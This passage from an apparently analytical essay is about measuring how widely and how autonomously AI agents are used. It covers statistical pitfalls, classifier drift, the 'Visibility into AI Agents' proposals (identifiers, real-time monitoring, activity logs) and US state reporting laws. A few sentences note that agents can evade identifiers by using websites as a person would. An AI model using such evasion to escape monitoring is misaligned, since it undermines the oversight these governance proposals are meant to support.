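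Practicality and domain generality each need a separate series. The series for practicality could track the success rate and cost of agents on a fixed set of real jobs, and the one for generality could track the number of fields in which a system reaches a fixed standard. The range of occupations shows where people use agents rather than what the agents can do, so it doesn't measure generality. A program that only sorts email could spread to nurses, lawyers and builders without gaining any new abilities, and a very general agent might have only programmers as users.

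Tracking the measures separately also helps explain a trend. If the share of users rises while success rates stay flat, the cause may be a new default setting or pressure from employers. If success rates rise but the share of users doesn't, something other than the agents' ability, such as price, security rules or habit, is probably limiting adoption.

### An average that falls while trust grows

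Any of these measures can mislead if the mix of users changes, just as average turn length can. Suppose a coding agent has 1,000 experienced users, who let it run with automatic approval in 40% of their sessions. A year later they do so in 42%, and 1,000 new users do so in 22%. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the overall share falls from 40% to 32%, even though the experienced users use automatic approval more often than before.

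| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 40% | 42% |
| Newcomers | None yet | 22% |
| All users | 40% | 32% |

The average fell by eight points although no one became more cautious. The experienced users' behaviour raised it by two points, and the arrival of the newcomers lowered it by ten.

The numbers are invented, but the rates resemble those that Anthropic found among new and experienced Claude Code users.

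The company can correct for this by following a fixed group of users, here the original 1,000, but that introduces another bias because the group's members gain experience every year. If each generation of users starts at 20% and drifts up to 40%, the fixed group will show rising autonomy even though each new generation behaves exactly like the last. The company should also compare each year's newcomers with the previous year's at the same stage, such as their 50th session.

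Users who leave can also distort the result. If a group has 500 cautious users who approve automatically in 20% of sessions and 500 trusting users who do so in 60%, the average is 40%. If half of the cautious users then give up on the product, the average rises to about 47%, although none of the remaining users has changed their behaviour. Comparing only the people present at both dates removes this effect, but the result then doesn't cover those who left.

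### Changes in the classifier

Companies can count tool calls directly, but they usually rely on a language model to judge whether a person reviewed an action or whether the action is hard to undo. When they replace that model, the figures may change even if agents and users behave as before. For example, if Anthropic replaced its classifier with one that no longer overestimated human involvement, agents would look more independent.

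The company can separate the effect of a new classifier from a change in how people work by keeping a fixed sample of, say, 10,000 old actions and rescoring it with each new classifier. Suppose the old classifier found human review in 70% of the sample and the new one finds it in 64%. If the new classifier finds review in 60% of this year's actions, the published series will show a drop of ten points, six from the change of classifier and four from a change in how people work.

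This correction assumes that the two classifiers differ by the same amount on new actions as on old ones. That becomes less likely as agents take on kinds of work missing from the frozen sample, so the company should add a fresh batch of actions each year and have both classifiers score it. Having people label part of the sample by hand would also help, since both classifiers can make the same mistake. Keeping customers' records for years conflicts with promises to delete them, so the sample would probably have to come from volunteers or the company's own staff.

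### Faster models and longer outputs

Counting steps instead of minutes avoids the problem of faster models shortening turns, but a better model may also need fewer steps, or put ten edits into one script that counts as a single tool call. Token counts can instead overstate growth in work, because they rise whenever models write more for each job. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. It is very unlikely that the legal employees were getting 13 times as much work done.

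To compare wages between years, economists correct for inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each time. AI companies could likewise run the same set of jobs on every new version of an agent. If those jobs took 40 steps last year and take 25 now, while users' own tasks still average 40, users' tasks have grown by about 60%. If the same jobs now use three times as many tokens, a 13-fold rise in tokens corresponds to only about four times as much work. The set of jobs would need occasional updating, as the basket of goods does.

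It also matters whether a measure counts turns or whole tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users seem to hand over the main job first and then ask for small changes. If they started asking for more of these changes, the average turn would look simpler even if the main jobs stayed the same size, a problem that counting whole tasks avoids.

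### Medians, denominators and targets

Averages also hide how unevenly people use agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The average would be the same whether everyone spent 20 hours or a quarter of users spent 50 hours and the rest spent ten. In the second case, the median would be ten. Publishing the median with a high percentile, such as the 99th, would show whether ordinary use is changing or only the heaviest use.

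Each percentage also needs a stated denominator. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 100 use AI and 10 of these use agents. A year later, 400 use AI and 20 of these use agents. Agent users have fallen from 10% to 5% of AI users but risen from 1% to 2% of adults. Both percentages are correct, but the share of adults is the better measure of how far agents have spread through the town.

The main choice in measuring depth is whether to average over actions or over tasks. Suppose the online shop's returns bot handles 2,000 claims a week in four actions each, with no review, while its coding agent does 50 tasks of 60 actions each and a programmer reviews half of those actions. People then review about 14% of all actions. If the shop instead calculates the share of actions reviewed in each task and averages across tasks, the result is about 1%, because nearly all the tasks are returns claims,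 which nobody reviews.

A measure can also become unreliable once someone has a reason to manipulate it. If an employer rewards staff for using many tokens, they may generate long reports that nobody reads. A rule that people must review 90% of actions could lead users to click "approve" without looking, and a limit on unreviewed steps would encourage developers to pack more into each step. One partial defence is to pair each measure with another that is harder to manipulate at the same time. For example, a high review rate is little evidence of careful review if people approve 99.9% of actions, typically within two seconds. Using different figures for tracking and for rewards is also safer.

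### Missing records

Even AI companies lack some of the data in usable form. Anthropic can't link its customers' API requests into sessions, so it can't tell whether a hundred tool calls came from one job or a hundred separate ones. As a result, it can't calculate independent steps per task for most of those customers' agents. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on linking requests without compromising privacy.

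Privacy rules also remove some of the rarest uses. Anthropic's system automatically leaves out any group of actions that comes from too few customers. A new and risky use of agents would normally start with only a few customers, so published figures will tend to miss it at first.

When people download models and run them on their own machines, the developer has no record of that use. Recorded use can therefore fall while total use rises. For example, if agents on companies' servers go from 80 tasks to 70 while those on private machines go from 20 to 60, the recorded total falls by an eighth but the true total rises by 30%. Surveys can include private agents if respondents know about them, which is one reason to keep surveys among the measures.

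### Agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known proposals for filling these gaps. Visibility here means information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper assesses three kinds of measure but does not recommend introducing them immediately.

An agent identifier is a mark on an output showing that an agent was involved. It could be a line in the header of a website request, which already names the program sending the request, or a watermark on an image. The identifier might show only that some agent was involved, or it might identify a particular agent and link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's developer, user, permissions and goal.

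Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with software, and stopping or flagging anything that breaks a rule, such as a payment above a set amount or an unusually large number of subagents. It doesn't require anyone to store what the agent did, which matters to customers with confidential data.

Activity logs record what an agent does, in anything from brief summaries to every input and output. Chan and colleagues suggest that the level of detail should depend on the risk. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm may appear long afterwards.

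The three could supply different measures in the set. If the returns bot's refund requests carried an identifier, the shop's bank could count payments by agents, which are hard to undo, but it wouldn't know whether anyone at the shop had reviewed them. The shop's log could show whether someone had, and how many steps each claim took. A monitoring program could keep running totals of both and discard the rest.

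Identifiers work only if agents carry them. Chan and colleagues note that an agent can avoid a website's interface for software and use the ordinary pages as a person would. They suggest that websites and banks could refuse agents without identifiers, and that companies that rent out computing power could ask their largest customers about privately run agents. Neither step would detect a small agent that runs on someone's own computer and uses websites like a person.

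Progress since then has been mainly in recommended practice. *Governing AI Agents*, a legal paper from January 2025, still described visibility into agents as limited. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for every running copy of an agent, not just for every type, so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical subagents. It also recommends logging the whole chain of actions and handovers between agents, which it notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires. Such records would make it much easier to count steps and to avoid mistaking one job for eleven. But they are meant to help organisations trace failures, and the recommendations would not make totals public.

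### The privacy objection

If agents handle people's shopping, letters and finances, the agents' logs record much of what those people do. Chan and colleagues raise this privacy objection to their own proposals. Because a few companies run most agents, a government that gained access to their logs could watch people more easily than before. Monitoring by computing providers would pose a greater privacy risk, since a handful of them serve much of the economy. Requiring identifiers from approved companies could also force people to use those companies' agents. CSET likewise warns that tools for visibility and control may conflict with privacy and security.

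Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage, including voluntary standards, free identifiers from a non-profit body, and rules that cover large businesses but not private individuals. They also suggest giving outsiders only aggregated statistics, perhaps with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a total so that the published result reveals almost nothing about any one person.

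The noise matters little for large totals. If it typically shifts a count by about 20, a national total of 12,480 tasks is still accurate, but a count of three tasks in one small town is useless. The six measures require only large totals, so privacy is a strong reason not to hand over detailed logs but a fairly weak reason not to publish these figures. The privacy objection still matters for rare and dangerous uses, because investigators may be able to examine those only in identifiable records.

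### What the law requires developers to report

Three US states have passed transparency laws for developers of the most advanced models, but their reporting rules don't require any of the six measures. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, lists what a developer must publish with each new frontier model, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The intended uses are the closest item to a usage figure, but they don't show what people actually do with a model.

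New York's law is very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts and renew it every two years.

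Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The law introduces annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will check from 2028 whether large developers comply with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Those rules don't require usage figures, so the auditors will have none to verify.

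All three laws require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could include figures on its own agents in these summaries, but it doesn't have to, and the laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. The laws also apply only to companies that train very large models, so a shop that runs a returns bot on someone else's model doesn't have to report anything.

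It is less clear whether the European Union requires usage figures to be reported. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the Californian and New York laws and lists their common duties: transparency reports, documents describing each model, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. Usage figures are not on the list, but the summary is too general to rule out a narrower EU requirement to report user numbers.

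Without usage figures, the incident reports will be hard to interpret. California will publish anonymised information on incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. If incidents double, the rate per task has doubled if the number of agentic tasks stayed the same, but has fallen by a third if that number tripled. New York has the simplest way to fix this, because its law allows the office in charge to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask each large developer for the number of agentic tasks and the share of actions that people reviewed, reported as totals that don't identify any customer.
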